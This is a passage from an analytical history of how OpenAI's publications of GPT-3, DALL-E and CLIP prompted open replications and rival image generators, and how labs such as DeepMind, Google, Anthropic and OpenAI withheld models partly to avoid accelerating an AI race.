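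Jack Clark, who had recently left OpenAI, criticised Google's help in March 2021. He pointed out that Google published principles for responsible AI while enabling the release of models that raised ethical problems, and that it did not have to say whether it had chosen to release them. A member of EleutherAI replied that the person who ran Google's programme knew exactly what the group was doing.

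Leahy had kept his copy of GPT-2 private to avoid setting a bad example. He now wanted an open GPT-3, mainly to help safety research. EleutherAI set out the reasons in *Why Release a Large Language Model*. The group argued that the first very powerful AI might be a scaled-up version of existing language models, and that researchers need the weights to understand how such models work inside. Small models are no substitute, because some abilities appear only in large ones. GPT-3 had already been in use without causing a catastrophe, which the group took as good evidence that models of its size were safe enough to study.

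The group also argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper. It reasoned that well-funded organisations then knew they could get such a model by spending enough money, and that nobody could stop them. If volunteers working in their spare time with donated chips could build one, the group said, "just about anyone can".

EleutherAI's volunteers failed to get beyond 20 billion parameters, which is evidence against that part of the argument. EleutherAI quoted an OpenAI estimate of a lead of six months at best, and a staff member told Shevlane that the protection OpenAI got from the cost of compute was "tiny", perhaps a year. But almost two years passed before anyone published a model meant to match GPT-3 and gave outside researchers the weights. EleutherAI's list of organisations already acquiring such capabilities is also weaker evidence than it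 seems, because it includes NVIDIA's and Microsoft's models from 2019 and early 2020, which predate GPT-3.

The argument about safety research has held up better. Leahy later conceded that releasing the 6-billion-parameter model might have been a mistake, but he didn't think it was. He pointed to research on the inner workings of language models that had depended on the model.

EleutherAI's members did not favour releasing everything. They wrote that they would not publish a model with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. According to Leahy, they were the first to find two ways of getting more out of language models, and initially kept both secret. One member said that some in the group wanted to stop at 20 billion parameters to avoid joining a race. This reluctance may have influenced what the group tried next, but the shortage of chips is enough to explain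 why it had got no further by February 2022. Black thought there was a 40% to 50% chance that the team had the skill to replicate GPT-3 and lacked only the compute. Cottier suspected this estimate was too optimistic.

### OPT and BLOOM

The developers who later released models of GPT-3's size presented them as a response to OpenAI's secrecy. When Meta published OPT-175B in May 2022, its researchers complained that restricted access had made it harder to study how and why large language models work, which had slowed progress on problems such as bias and toxic language. They offered the weights to researchers who applied. Two months later BigScience, an international collaboration that included members of EleutherAI, released BLOOM to everyone. BigScience said it wanted more than a few industrial laboratories to be able to use such models fully. French research agencies had given it €3 million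 of computing time on a public supercomputer.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-3 gave others a motive to build their own models, much as withholding GPT-2 had. Copies of GPT-2 appeared within about seven months, but Meta and BigScience took two years to produce their alternatives to GPT-3, mainly because the computing cost so much more.

The cost of training a large language model had fallen by the time Meta built OPT-175B. Rethink Priorities estimated that the final training run cost $1.7 million, about a seventh of its estimate for GPT-3, and that the core team had 11 people, compared with 25 for GPT-3. Newer chips account for much of the difference in cost. Meta also used work that others had published, including NVIDIA's Megatron code and part of EleutherAI's Pile dataset.

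Whether Meta matched GPT-3 is debatable. Its model, OPT-175B, was about 2% less accurate on average across 14 tests. Cottier originally counted that as close enough, but later wrote that he probably would not have classed it as a successful replication. By that stricter standard, nobody had replicated GPT-3 two years after the paper, though several companies had built better models with slightly different aims.

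OPT-175B and BLOOM probably did little to speed up the leading laboratories. Cottier guessed that access to the two models would bring forward improvements on particular tasks by about half a month (0 to 2 months), since more people could experiment with prompts and further training. He expected no significant effect on the more basic abilities that come from training with more compute and data. He was 90% confident that the training code for these models and for GPT-NeoX-20B would bring forward the leading developers' future releases by no more than a month, because those developers already had their own code.

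## Image generators, 2021 to 2022

For two years, the cost of computing kept outsiders from getting a model the size of GPT-3. Image generators were cheaper to build. OpenAI showed DALL-E in January 2021 but did not let anyone use it, and volunteers had a crude copy running by July. In August 2022, Stability AI, a London start-up, gave away a generator comparable to OpenAI's latest.

### DALL-E and CLIP

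On 5 January 2021 OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021) presented pictures that a network had generated from captions. DALL-E could combine things that never occur together, but it was unreliable with several objects at once. Given a caption describing a hedgehog in a red hat, yellow gloves, a blue shirt and green trousers, it might mix up the colours.

DALL-E works like a language model whose vocabulary includes pieces of pictures. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021) describes how one network first compresses each image into a 32 by 32 grid of "tokens", each with 8,192 possible values. The main network therefore handles 1,024 tokens per image instead of almost 200,000 numbers. It has 12 billion parameters and learned from 250 million captioned images to continue a caption with picture tokens, one after another. The other half of the first network then turns those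 tokens into a picture.

OpenAI announced a second system, CLIP, at the same time. CLIP turns a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers, and training on 400 million pairs made the lists similar when the caption fits the picture. OpenAI used this similarity as a score. For each caption in its interactive examples, DALL-E made 512 pictures and OpenAI displayed only the 32 that CLIP scored highest. OpenAI disclosed this selection and wrote that it could dramatically affect quality.

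OpenAI kept DALL-E's main network private and published code only for the part that compresses images. It published CLIP's weights, but not the 400 million image-text pairs it trained the model on. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), most people who replicate CLIP still have to use other data.

Several developers then built related systems, and most of them gave some account of what OpenAI had to do with it.

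| System | First public | Developer | OpenAI's part, by the makers' account |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogView | May 2021 | Tsinghua University, Alibaba and the Beijing Academy of AI | Had the same idea independently and published first |
| DALL-E mini | July 2021 | Boris Dayma and other volunteers | Made the model they were reproducing |
| LAION-400M, a dataset | August 2021 | LAION, a volunteer group | Made them want an open equivalent |
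| ruDALL-E | November 2021 | Sber, a Russian bank | Made the model they were recreating |
| Latent diffusion | December 2021 | Universities in Munich and Heidelberg, with the company Runway | A point of comparison; the aim was to save computing |
| Imagen | May 2022 | Google | A point of comparison; work was already under way |
| Midjourney | July 2022 | A small company of the same name | Published no paper; its founder dated the first tests to September 2021 |
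| Stable Diffusion | August 2022 | Stability AI and academic partners | An inspiration |

### Copies of DALL-E, and CogView

Dayma's team built DALL-E mini at an event organised by Hugging Face and Google Cloud. In their report, *DALL·E mini*, they wrote that they had tried to reproduce OpenAI's results with a model 27 times smaller. They trained it for three days on a single Google TPU device, which cost very little compared with training GPT-3. They acknowledged that its pictures were worse than DALL-E's.

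The description of Sber AI's *ruDALL-E Malevich (XL)* calls it a model for Russian "recreating OpenAI's DALL·E". It has 1.3 billion parameters and learned from 120 million image-text pairs, and Sber also trained a version as large as OpenAI's. In Serokell's interview *How Sber Built ruDALL-E* (2021), Sber's Sergei Markov refers to the design in OpenAI's paper and mentions that Sber follows new publications closely. Like Naver and the Chinese companies after GPT-3, Sber had a market in its own language to serve, but it didn't need to work out a method because OpenAI had published one.

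CogView is harder to classify. Ding, Yang and colleagues (2021) write in *CogView* that DALL-E "independently proposed the same idea" and came out earlier. CogView's idea was nearly identical to DALL-E's, and its 4-billion-parameter network was trained on 30 million pictures with Chinese captions.

CogView appeared about twenty weeks after DALL-E. Its developers trained it on 512 NVIDIA chips for 144,000 steps of 6.7 million tokens each, or about 960 billion tokens, though elsewhere they give 96 billion, which doesn't match those figures. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the total was about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. If each chip performed 20 to 40 trillion operations a second, the run took two to four weeks. That leaves about four months for collecting data, solving the numerical problems that the team found hardest, and writing the paper. The dates therefore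 don't rule out a project that began the day after OpenAI's post, though that would have been quick work.

The argument that CogView was developed independently of DALL-E relies on earlier published work. Researchers had been compressing images into tokens since 2017, and in December 2020 a group in Heidelberg combined this method with the type of network used in GPT. The remaining step was to add captions and scale up. The CogView team wrote that the idea "comes naturally", and *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025), a survey, also calls CogView concurrent with DALL-E. But the survey was written without special access to the team's plans, and researchers get more credit for an independent idea than for a copy. The team may well have started before January and then hurried, as DeepMind seems to have done with Gopher.

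### LAION and the missing data

The clearest statements that DALL-E prompted other work come from the founders of LAION. Christoph Schuhmann, a high-school teacher in Hamburg, was spending time on a chat server for AI enthusiasts when OpenAI presented DALL-E. Gulf News reported in 2023 that he was "both inspired and concerned", fearing that the technology would end up with two or three companies. Another founder, Jenia Jitsev of the Jülich supercomputing centre, said in Helmholtz's *Artificial Intelligence for All!* (2023) that when the group saw DALL-E, it was "immediately clear" that they wanted such a model to be freely available for study. LAION's founders told Falling Walls, a science foundation, that they began by training an open replication of DALL-E and then turned to collecting data.

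These recollections come from people who were by then well known for LAION, but the group's work in 2021 supports their accounts. In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) said they wanted to close the gap with the private datasets behind DALL-E and CLIP. They tested their data by training a small copy of DALL-E on one consumer graphics card.

The group took web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive, and extracted images with the descriptions that websites attach for blind users. Many of these descriptions have nothing to do with the image, so the volunteers used OpenAI's CLIP to score how well each pair matched and discarded those below 0.3, which left 413 million. For the larger LAION-5B, they started with about 50 billion pairs and used slightly lower thresholds. About 90% failed, leaving 5.85 billion.

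OpenAI had withheld its data but published a tool that helped others make a substitute. Jitsev said later tests showed that the method also works without CLIP's filtering, though the resulting models perform worse unless they get more data. The CLIP weights therefore saved the volunteers effort and improved the result, but probably weren't essential. Schuhmann put the budget at perhaps $10,000, which came from donors.

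*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) reported that the group's own versions of CLIP, trained on 400 million of these pairs, matched OpenAI's or came close. Google also used LAION-400M to help train Imagen, one of the few cases in which a leading laboratory used something from a volunteer replication. The dataset probably didn't speed Google up much, because Google researchers had already assembled private collections of 1.8 billion and 6.6 billion pairs.

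A speaker in GoTranscript's *How Colab Hackers Sparked the Text-to-Image Boom (Full Transcript)* recalls that hobbyists tried to replicate DALL-E by connecting CLIP to existing image generators and adjusting the picture until CLIP's score for it rose. They shared improvements on Twitter, Reddit and Discord. They needed CLIP's weights to do this, because DALL-E's samples and paper would not have been enough.

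### DALL-E 2 and the generators of 2022

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022. It used diffusion, in which a network learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a picture step by step, guided by the caption. Its pictures were far more realistic than those of the first DALL-E. Ilya Sutskever told Fortune (2022) that the system was an important step towards AGI. OpenAI first gave access to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, then to about 1,000 more people a week.

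Google announced Imagen 47 days later, on 23 May, and reported better results than DALL-E 2 on a standard test of realism. It had trained each of Imagen's networks for 2.5 million steps. If Google had started on the day of OpenAI's announcement, it would have had to complete a step every 1.6 seconds, with no time for experiments beforehand, so it was almost certainly developing Imagen already. However, Google must have added the comparison with DALL-E 2 after 6 April, and it may have chosen to publish sooner because of DALL-E 2. The Washington Post, in an article that Automation Alley excerpted that September, wrote that DALL-E had "triggered an explosion" of image generators. It added that Google and Meta had quickly revealed similar systems already in development, which suggests that DALL-E 2 prompted the disclosures more than the research.

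Google did not release Imagen, citing its biases. Midjourney opened its generator to the public on 12 July 2022. Its founder, David Holz, told The Verge that summer that the company had begun testing the technology in September 2021, seven months before DALL-E 2 but well after DALL-E and CLIP.

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion's weights on 22 August, a few days after someone had leaked them. That autumn, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew argued in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat* that OpenAI shared the blame for the harm that followed, above all fake pornography of real people. They found that OpenAI's filters had worked well on DALL-E 2 itself. But OpenAI had supplied the proof of concept and published much of the method, and in their view just knowing that something can be done makes a copy easier to fund. They noted that OpenAI's long report on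 DALL-E 2's risks barely mentioned copying, beyond a remark that the system might "accelerate" good and bad uses of image generation. They said Stability AI had confirmed that DALL-E 2 was a principal inspiration.

Stable Diffusion extended latent diffusion, which researchers in Munich and Heidelberg had published in December 2021, before DALL-E 2, so "copycat" is too strong a word for the technology. Their method needs much less computing because it removes noise from a compressed version of the picture. *Text-to-Image GAN with Pretrained Representations* (2025) gives the same purpose, to make training possible with limited resources. The Heidelberg researchers had also written the December 2020 paper that preceded DALL-E. LAION had released its dataset, LAION-5B, a week before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2.

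Stable Diffusion's final training took about 150,000 chip-hours, or 24 days on 256 chips. That fits easily into the 138 days between DALL-E 2's announcement and Stable Diffusion's release, so DALL-E 2 could have affected how much Stability AI spent and how soon it released the model. The first DALL-E probably contributed more, because it led to LAION's dataset.

A commenter on the essay objected that if OpenAI didn't work on image generators, someone else would. Casper and his co-authors replied that such systems were probably inevitable but "not this soon", and that a delay would have given regulators and safety researchers time. If Google would have published Imagen in May anyway, DALL-E 2 brought the proof of concept forward by only seven weeks. If Google published because OpenAI had, withholding DALL-E 2 could have delayed the proof of concept much longer. Even then, people with the latent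 diffusion paper and LAION's data would have had most of what they needed to build an image generator.

### The end of the waiting list

On 28 September 2022, 37 days after Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, OpenAI let anyone sign up for DALL-E 2. Opening sign-ups required no new training run, so OpenAI could have done it in response to Stability AI. In *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), however, OpenAI credited better safety filters and named no competitor.

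OpenAI began its expansion 33 days before Stable Diffusion's release. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), dated 20 July, promised to invite a million people over the following weeks and set prices for extra pictures. Midjourney had opened to the public eight days earlier, but OpenAI probably needed longer than that to prepare paid accounts for a million people. OpenAI's September post misdated this step to June, before Midjourney opened, which makes the expansion look more independent of its rivals than it was.

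By late September OpenAI certainly had a motive to hurry. Romero (2022) wrote in *What You May Have Missed #3* that DALL-E "isn't as attractive as it was in April" and that most readers either had access or were already using Stable Diffusion or Midjourney. A commenter quoted in *DALL-E Now Available Without Waitlist* (2022) thought OpenAI had "missed the boat". These remarks show what users thought, and OpenAI's managers almost certainly knew it. Still, 1.5 million people were already using DALL-E 2, so the waiting list had probably nearly served its purpose. Stable Diffusion may have shortened it by some weeks, but is unlikely to have done much more.

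On 3 November 2022, OpenAI invited developers to build DALL·E into their own products (*DALL·E API now available in public beta*, 2022). It had been testing this with several customers since at least the day it dropped the waiting list.

### Two video generators in six days

Meta announced Make-A-Video, which produced short clips from written descriptions, on 29 September 2022. Google followed with Imagen Video on 5 October. Google couldn't have built the system in six days, although to a newspaper reader it looked like a reply to Meta. Imagen Video was a chain of seven diffusion networks with 11.6 billion parameters in total, and Google had to train all seven, evaluate the results and write a paper.

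The academic calendar explains the timing better than rivalry does. Papers for ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, were due on 28 September, so Meta and Google were both finishing video projects that month. Meta's researchers submitted Make-A-Video, and researchers at Google submitted Phenaki, another video generator, which Google also publicized on 5 October.

In the six days after Meta's announcement, Google could have picked a publication date, prepared a web page and chosen its best clips. The announcement may have influenced any of these, but it can't have influenced the decision to work on video, which Google must have made months earlier. Neither company released its model at the time, so outsiders again received samples and a paper. Both companies had trained partly on LAION datasets, Meta on LAION-5B and Google on LAION-400M.

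### Samples, products, weights and money

The DALL-E samples that OpenAI published in January 2021 persuaded people to start projects. Schuhmann and Jitsev wanted an open version after seeing only these selected samples, and Dayma's team and Sber set out to reproduce the model. Except for Sber, a large bank, they had far fewer resources than OpenAI. There is no comparable testimony from Google or Meta, which already had their own research under way and may have gained little from the samples beyond a reason to publish.

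OpenAI's paper gave imitators a method for building their own models, and CLIP's weights gave them a working component. LAION used CLIP to filter its data, hobbyists used it to guide the images they generated, and Stability AI built part of it into Stable Diffusion to interpret captions. For small developers, the CLIP weights probably saved more time than anything else OpenAI released in 2021 and 2022.

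Usable products had their largest effect on the public and on investors. Sam Altman told MIT Technology Review that DALL-E 2 was "the first AI technology that has caught fire with regular people". It took two and a half months to reach a million users, according to MIT Technology Review's *Generative AI is changing everything*, while Stability AI's paid website for Stable Diffusion passed a million in less than half that time. OpenAI's restrictions on access also sent people to its imitators. Freethink's *Text-to-image AIs are changing art forever* recommended Midjourney and DALL-E mini (renamed Craiyon) to readers who didn't want to wait for DALL-E 2. Craiyon had gone viral in June, two months after OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, and was making about 50,000 pictures a day, according to *Text-to-Image Goes Viral*. DALL-E 2's fame was not the only reason for Craiyon's popularity, since its developers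 had improved it shortly before.

Emad Mostaque, a former hedge-fund manager who ran Stability AI, offered to pay for LAION's computing with no conditions attached. The volunteers thought he was a crank, but about four weeks later they had access to chips that would normally have cost $9,000 or $10,000. Mostaque wanted to train a product on LAION's data, so he had a commercial reason to be generous, as did Google and CoreWeave when they supplied computing to volunteers copying GPT-2 and GPT-3. In November 2022, the Weights & Biases interview *Emad Mostaque* still presented Stability AI as a supplier of computing to groups of open-source developers.

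Investors moved quickly once people could use Stable Diffusion. Forbes reported in early September, about two weeks after its release, that Stability AI was discussing an investment that would value the company at up to $1 billion. On 17 October Stability AI announced that it had raised $101 million from Coatue, Lightspeed Venture Partners and O'Shaughnessy Ventures. Coatue explained its investment by saying that open-source AI could unlock human creativity. Investors write such statements for publicity, and it's unclear from this one whether Coatue was reacting to DALL-E 2, to Stable Diffusion's users or to other investors' interest. The speed of the talks suggests it was reacting to the users, since Stability AI had little else to show that was new since July.

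A day later Jasper, a company in Texas, announced that it had raised $125 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion. Insight Partners led the round, and Coatue took part in this one too. Jasper sold software that wrote advertisements and blog posts and already had tens of thousands of paying customers, which gave investors a more ordinary reason to invest than any demonstration. Together, the two companies had raised $226 million six weeks before ChatGPT's release. But only Stability AI was competing with OpenAI to build models. Jasper relied mainly on GPT-3, so part of its spending went to OpenAI.

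## Capabilities kept quiet to avoid speeding up rivals

In October 2022, while investors were putting money into Stability AI and Jasper, OpenAI and Anthropic had language models that the public didn't know about. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August. Anthropic, a San Francisco company that former OpenAI staff had started in early 2021, had a chatbot called Claude. DeepMind had kept Gopher secret for a year before announcing it, and Google had described two large models, LaMDA and PaLM, without opening them to the general public.

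Any of these decisions might have slowed competitors down, but only Anthropic and OpenAI have said that this was part of the purpose, and both had other reasons too.

| Model | What the developer held back | For how long | Reason given at the time | Reason given later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (DeepMind) | News of the model, and its weights, code and data | A year for the news; the rest was still private at the end of 2022 | None, as the model was secret | Limiting the spread of things that could do harm (said of the weights, code and data) |
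| LaMDA and PaLM (Google) | Weights and general access | General access until 2023; Google never released the weights | Partly the risk of misuse | Ethical concerns, according to a former engineer |
| Claude (Anthropic) | News of the model and access to it | Six months to a year, depending on the starting point | None, as the model was secret | Safety research, doubts about how it would behave, and not starting a race |
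| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | News of the model and access to it | About seven months after training | None before the launch | Safety work, partly because of the risk of racing |

### Gopher's year of secrecy

DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020 but did not make it public until 8 December 2021, in *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021). Cottier estimated, using the same method as for GPT-3, that DeepMind could have published nine months sooner.

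That may overstate how much of the delay was deliberate. DeepMind published two other papers on the same day as the Gopher paper, and in one, its ethics team sorted 21 possible harms of language models into six groups. If DeepMind wanted to publish all three together, the Gopher paper had to wait until the other two were ready.

DeepMind doesn't seem to have explained the delay in public. Geoffrey Irving told Cottier that it had kept Gopher's weights, code and training data private to reduce "diffusion of objects that can cause harm if not aligned further" (that is, made to behave more reliably as people intend). Cottier guessed that the paper was late for the same reason. Irving was talking about what others might do with the model, and didn't mention rivals speeding up. He also recalled that the people who worked on Gopher had begun scaling up language models to use them in safety research,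 which doesn't require publicity.

The secrecy seems to have misled at least some outsiders. On the day of the announcement, Kahn (2021) wrote in Fortune (*DeepMind debuts massive language A.I. that approaches human-level reading comprehension*) that DeepMind had done far less work on language than OpenAI, Microsoft, Baidu and several others, although it had already had a better model than GPT-3 for a year. In the 2013 race model, competitors have less reason to cut corners if they believe a rival is far behind, so this false impression could have made the race a little safer. But developers at leading laboratories told Cottier informally that news of unpublished models sometimes travels between them, so DeepMind's competitors may have known about the model.

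Cottier thought DeepMind's delay in publishing the Gopher paper had probably slowed the spread of similar models significantly, mainly because the paper contained a lot of practical advice on training them. But four such models came out during the delay, including one from Microsoft and NVIDIA with nearly twice as many parameters as Gopher. Their developers evidently already believed that scale was worth paying for, though the advice might have saved them some time.

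DeepMind's other paper that day also makes it hard to believe that racing was its main concern. It described Retro, a system that looks up relevant passages in a database of 2 trillion words while it writes. According to Kahn, DeepMind said that a Retro model with 7 billion parameters could match GPT-3, which is 25 times larger. If DeepMind had been anxious not to speed up its rivals, it would probably not have told them how to get GPT-3's performance from a much smaller model. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its vice president of research, also told Kahn that selling Gopher was not "the focus right now", so DeepMind had little to lose by waiting.

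### LaMDA and PaLM

Google published papers about its models but kept the models themselves private. The paper on LaMDA, a model designed for conversation, came out in January 2022, and the one on PaLM in April. An unnamed staff member at an AI company told Cottier that PaLM's publication was probably delayed by a couple of months, but Cottier never found out why. The general public could not use a version of LaMDA until 2023, when Google put one into its chatbot Bard.

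Cottier asked Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, why the company had not released the language models Turc knew about. Turc answered that "ethical concerns were the single most important reason" and gave LaMDA as an example. Turc admitted that this could sound like public relations, but believed that every manager above them had been genuinely worried about such models falling into the wrong hands. Google was wary of using the models even in its own internal products. The account is fairly credible because Turc no longer worked at Google and brought up the public relations objection unprompted, but it covers only one chain of managers.

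Google had no consistent rule for releasing its models. It released T5, a model with 11 billion parameters, in October 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the largest version of GPT-2. It released the much larger Switch Transformer in January 2021, but not GShard, which it had described three months earlier. In September 2021, it published some of the code for FLAN but apparently did not release the model.

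Turc didn't mention racing, and Google's conduct doesn't suggest it was a concern either. Publishing a paper but withholding the weights makes misuse harder, but still gives competitors the information they most need. The PaLM paper showed that a model with 540 billion parameters was still better than smaller ones. In Bostrom's terms, Google withheld a data hazard, the weights, but published an idea hazard.

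Even so, Google's caution may have delayed public competition over chatbots more than any decision intended to delay it. Google had described LaMDA, a conversational model, ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If Google had put LaMDA on a free website in early 2022, that competition might have started then. But LaMDA might also have disappointed people, and there is no way to know how they would have reacted.

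### Claude in 2022

Some of Anthropic's founders had worked out the scaling laws and led the training of GPT-3, so they had helped to publish the results that Connor Leahy considered so dangerous. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sets out a different policy. The company generally doesn't publish research that makes AI more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. It also aims to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities (even without publication)". People can draw conclusions from a demonstration even if they never learn how the system works.

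Anthropic dated the training of the first Claude to spring 2022. Perrigo wrote in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 article for Time, that the company decided that summer not to release it, just after training had finished and about three months before ChatGPT came out. Claude was released publicly in March 2023, according to NDTV. Anthropic therefore waited ten months to a year counting from the spring, or a little over six months counting from the end of August. The shorter figure fits the account its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave at a 2025 Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

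Anthropic did not publicly explain why it had held Claude back until after ChatGPT was out. In March 2023, it wrote that it had decided to use Claude for safety research instead of deploying it, and that it was now deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. That gap is relevant only if Anthropic was worried about showing people something new. If it had been waiting only for the results of safety tests, Claude would have been ready when the tests were finished, whatever other companies had released by then.

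Amodei has since talked more openly about racing. Perrigo reported that Amodei had wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. At CFR in 2025, Amodei gave two reasons: Anthropic wasn't sure of the model's safety properties, and it wasn't sure it wanted "to be the ones to kind of kick off a race". Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes a February 2026 podcast interview in which he described a fear of starting an "arms race" that would leave too little time for safety.

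The main idea of this story was already present in March 2023, though the part about racing has grown with each telling. The story also benefits Anthropic, which sells AI and wants a reputation for caution. Somebody who had talked with Amodei in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, later recalled much the same plan. Anthropic would build leading models for safety research, give outsiders access only to second-best ones, and let somebody else push the public frontier forward before catching up. In *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, an online discussion of the 2023 document, a commenter reported hearing something similar from an employee. Anthropic wanted to be close enough to the front to keep its research relevant, but not so close that it would intensify the race. Both accounts are recollections, and a memo from 2022 would be better evidence.

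*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of CSET, discussed Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude as a "costly signal", a statement or action that others can believe because the sender would lose something by going back on it. The paper said a company can send such a signal by tying its hands with a public promise, sinking money into something at the start, committing to later payments in instalments, or paying up front for something that may recover its cost. It put Claude under instalment costs because Anthropic had accepted losses that it could not recover over time, and it took the delay as a sign that Anthropic was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to spur. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, which made the praise for a competitor awkward.

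Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 couldn't have been a signal to competitors at the time, because they didn't know Claude existed. Until Anthropic told people about the decision, it could affect the race only by keeping the capability hidden. It did work as a signal afterwards, and Perrigo found that many people in AI safety trusted Amodei more than other executives because of it.

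### GPT-4 and the forecasters

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, a little over seven months after it began preparing the model for release. It first wrote in the system card that it had spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration. In the final version, it changed this to six months and noted in a footnote that some of the work, such as safety tests on earlier versions of the model, had started before that.

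OpenAI said that concern about racing was one reason it waited six months to launch GPT-4, but it is impossible to tell how much time that concern added. OpenAI was testing and retraining the model throughout. If that work needed all six months, GPT-4 would have launched on the same day without any concern about rivals.

The forecasting exercise is more informative about what OpenAI believed. OpenAI asked the forecasters it had recruited to compare different launch dates and different ways of publicising and selling the model. It defined acceleration risk through "concrete indicators" so that the predictions would be about something observable, but it did not list the indicators. The forecasters predicted less acceleration if OpenAI waited another six months or publicised the model more quietly.

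OpenAI didn't take the first piece of advice, to delay the launch until September 2023, and gave no reason. It may have thought that most of the benefit had come from the months it had already waited, or that a competitor would launch first. Without knowing how large an effect the forecasters predicted, nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether the decision was right. It would be much easier to reject a delay that slowed rivals by two weeks than one that slowed them by half a year.

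OpenAI doubted that publicizing a new capability quietly would achieve much when people could easily try it. It then offered GPT-4 through ChatGPT, which by March 2023 was about the most conspicuous place to put a new language model. Other companies were already building products on GPT-4 as launch partners. OpenAI had also asked the forecasters about ways of selling the model, but it didn't report their predictions.

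In a separate evaluation, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 would affect international stability mostly by increasing demand for competing products in other countries. Something similar had happened with Naver and the Chinese companies after GPT-3, which worked best in English and so left a market open for others. OpenAI also listed conditions that could speed things up further, including government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, know-how that scientists pass on in person, and existing export controls. Export controls were presumably included because a country that can't buy a technology has more reason to develop its own.

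OpenAI called its approach to forecasting acceleration experimental, but it was a more serious attempt than any the laboratories are known to have made before the earlier demonstrations. OpenAI's staff had found such questions hard to settle in the abstract when they discussed the scaling laws in 2020. By 2023, the company was at least asking people to make predictions about them. In the system card, OpenAI also predicted that GPT-4 would speed up the development of new applications. Competitors have another reason to invest when they see many new applications on sale.

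### ChatGPT's quiet launch, and what the waiting achieved

ChatGPT is the best available test of whether quiet publicity limits attention. According to CSET, OpenAI meant it to be a relatively inconspicuous "research preview" and built it on GPT-3.5, a model that many of its customers were already using. Yet it set off what Perrigo called a frenzy of hype and investment. The main novelty was that anyone could talk to the model on a free website. GPT-3 had also become famous only when users began to post what it had written. In both cases, attention came when people could try the system or watch others using it. A subdued announcement can probably keep a paper obscure for a while, but it does very little to hide a product that people enjoy showing to their friends. Still, ChatGPT's quiet launch might have delayed the rush by a few days or weeks.

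If Claude was ready at the end of August 2022 and would have caused as much excitement as ChatGPT, Anthropic delayed the race by three months by withholding it, until ChatGPT came out at the end of November. Anthropic kept Claude back for more than three months after that, but the race had already started, so the extra time was useful only for safety testing. If an early version had been fit for release at the end of May, the delay would have been six months. Both figures are upper limits, because a start-up with about 50 employees might have attracted far less notice than OpenAI did.

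One online commenter suspected that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT partly because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude, but put the chance at only 30%. The commenter offered no evidence beyond a belief that word of Claude had reached OpenAI's staff. If the suspicion were correct, withholding Claude from the public would have done little to keep it secret from OpenAI, the most important competitor.

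OpenAI partly defeated the purpose of holding back GPT-4 by releasing ChatGPT less than four months after it finished training GPT-4. The delay may have calmed competitors, but ChatGPT alarmed them at the same time. CSET made a similar point about OpenAI's reputation. Researchers received the GPT-4 system card well, but ChatGPT, released four months earlier, overshadowed it as a sign of OpenAI's commitment to safety.

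Gopher stayed secret the longest, and DeepMind's competitors published nothing clearly better in the meantime. But by 2021 they had seen GPT-3. A better model of the same kind would have surprised them less, so publishing Gopher sooner would probably have sped them up by less than the six months Cottier attributed to GPT-3.

Delaying release had benefits even if it didn't slow competitors down. Anthropic had a strong model for its safety research nearly a year before it had customers. OpenAI reported that the released GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for content that its rules forbid. That improvement came from training methods OpenAI refined in the months before release.

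### The objection that somebody else takes the lead

Critics of restraint can point to Anthropic's experience. A race began anyway, and Perrigo thought the decision had probably cost the company billions of dollars. In February 2026 Amodei called it "very commercially expensive". If careful laboratories wait and careless ones don't, the careless ones get the customers, and with them the money and staff to build the next generation of models. Amodei compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. Similarly, the market rewards a company that takes risks, even if every company would prefer that none did.

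Money matters more in this argument as models become more expensive. Amodei told Perrigo that Claude 3, released in March 2024, had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, and predicted that leading models would cost about $1 billion in 2024. On that trend, the next generation would cost around $10 billion. A laboratory that gives up income early may later be unable to afford to build the systems it wants to make safe. Anthropic had this in mind in 2023 when it warned that too much caution could leave safety researchers working only on models far behind the best.

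One reply is that a laboratory can still study a model it withholds, as Anthropic did with Claude in 2022. Anthropic lost potential customers but did not fall behind technically. By the time of Perrigo's article, it had raised more than $7 billion and had about 500 employees, and Claude 3 was by some measures the most capable system on the market. Giving up its lead had therefore not put it permanently behind. But Anthropic is only one company, and it recovered by competing. Some of its critics told Perrigo that building such models adds to competitive pressure no matter how much safety research the builder does.

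A second reply is that nobody else may have been about to take the lead. Cottier thought OpenAI might have been able to publish GPT-3 and the scaling laws later and still be first, though he wasn't confident of this. He estimated that another developer would have needed about six months to produce either result. He argued that developers should examine more carefully whether they are in a race to publish, because the harm from speeding up the field could outweigh the good of publishing first and setting a responsible example.

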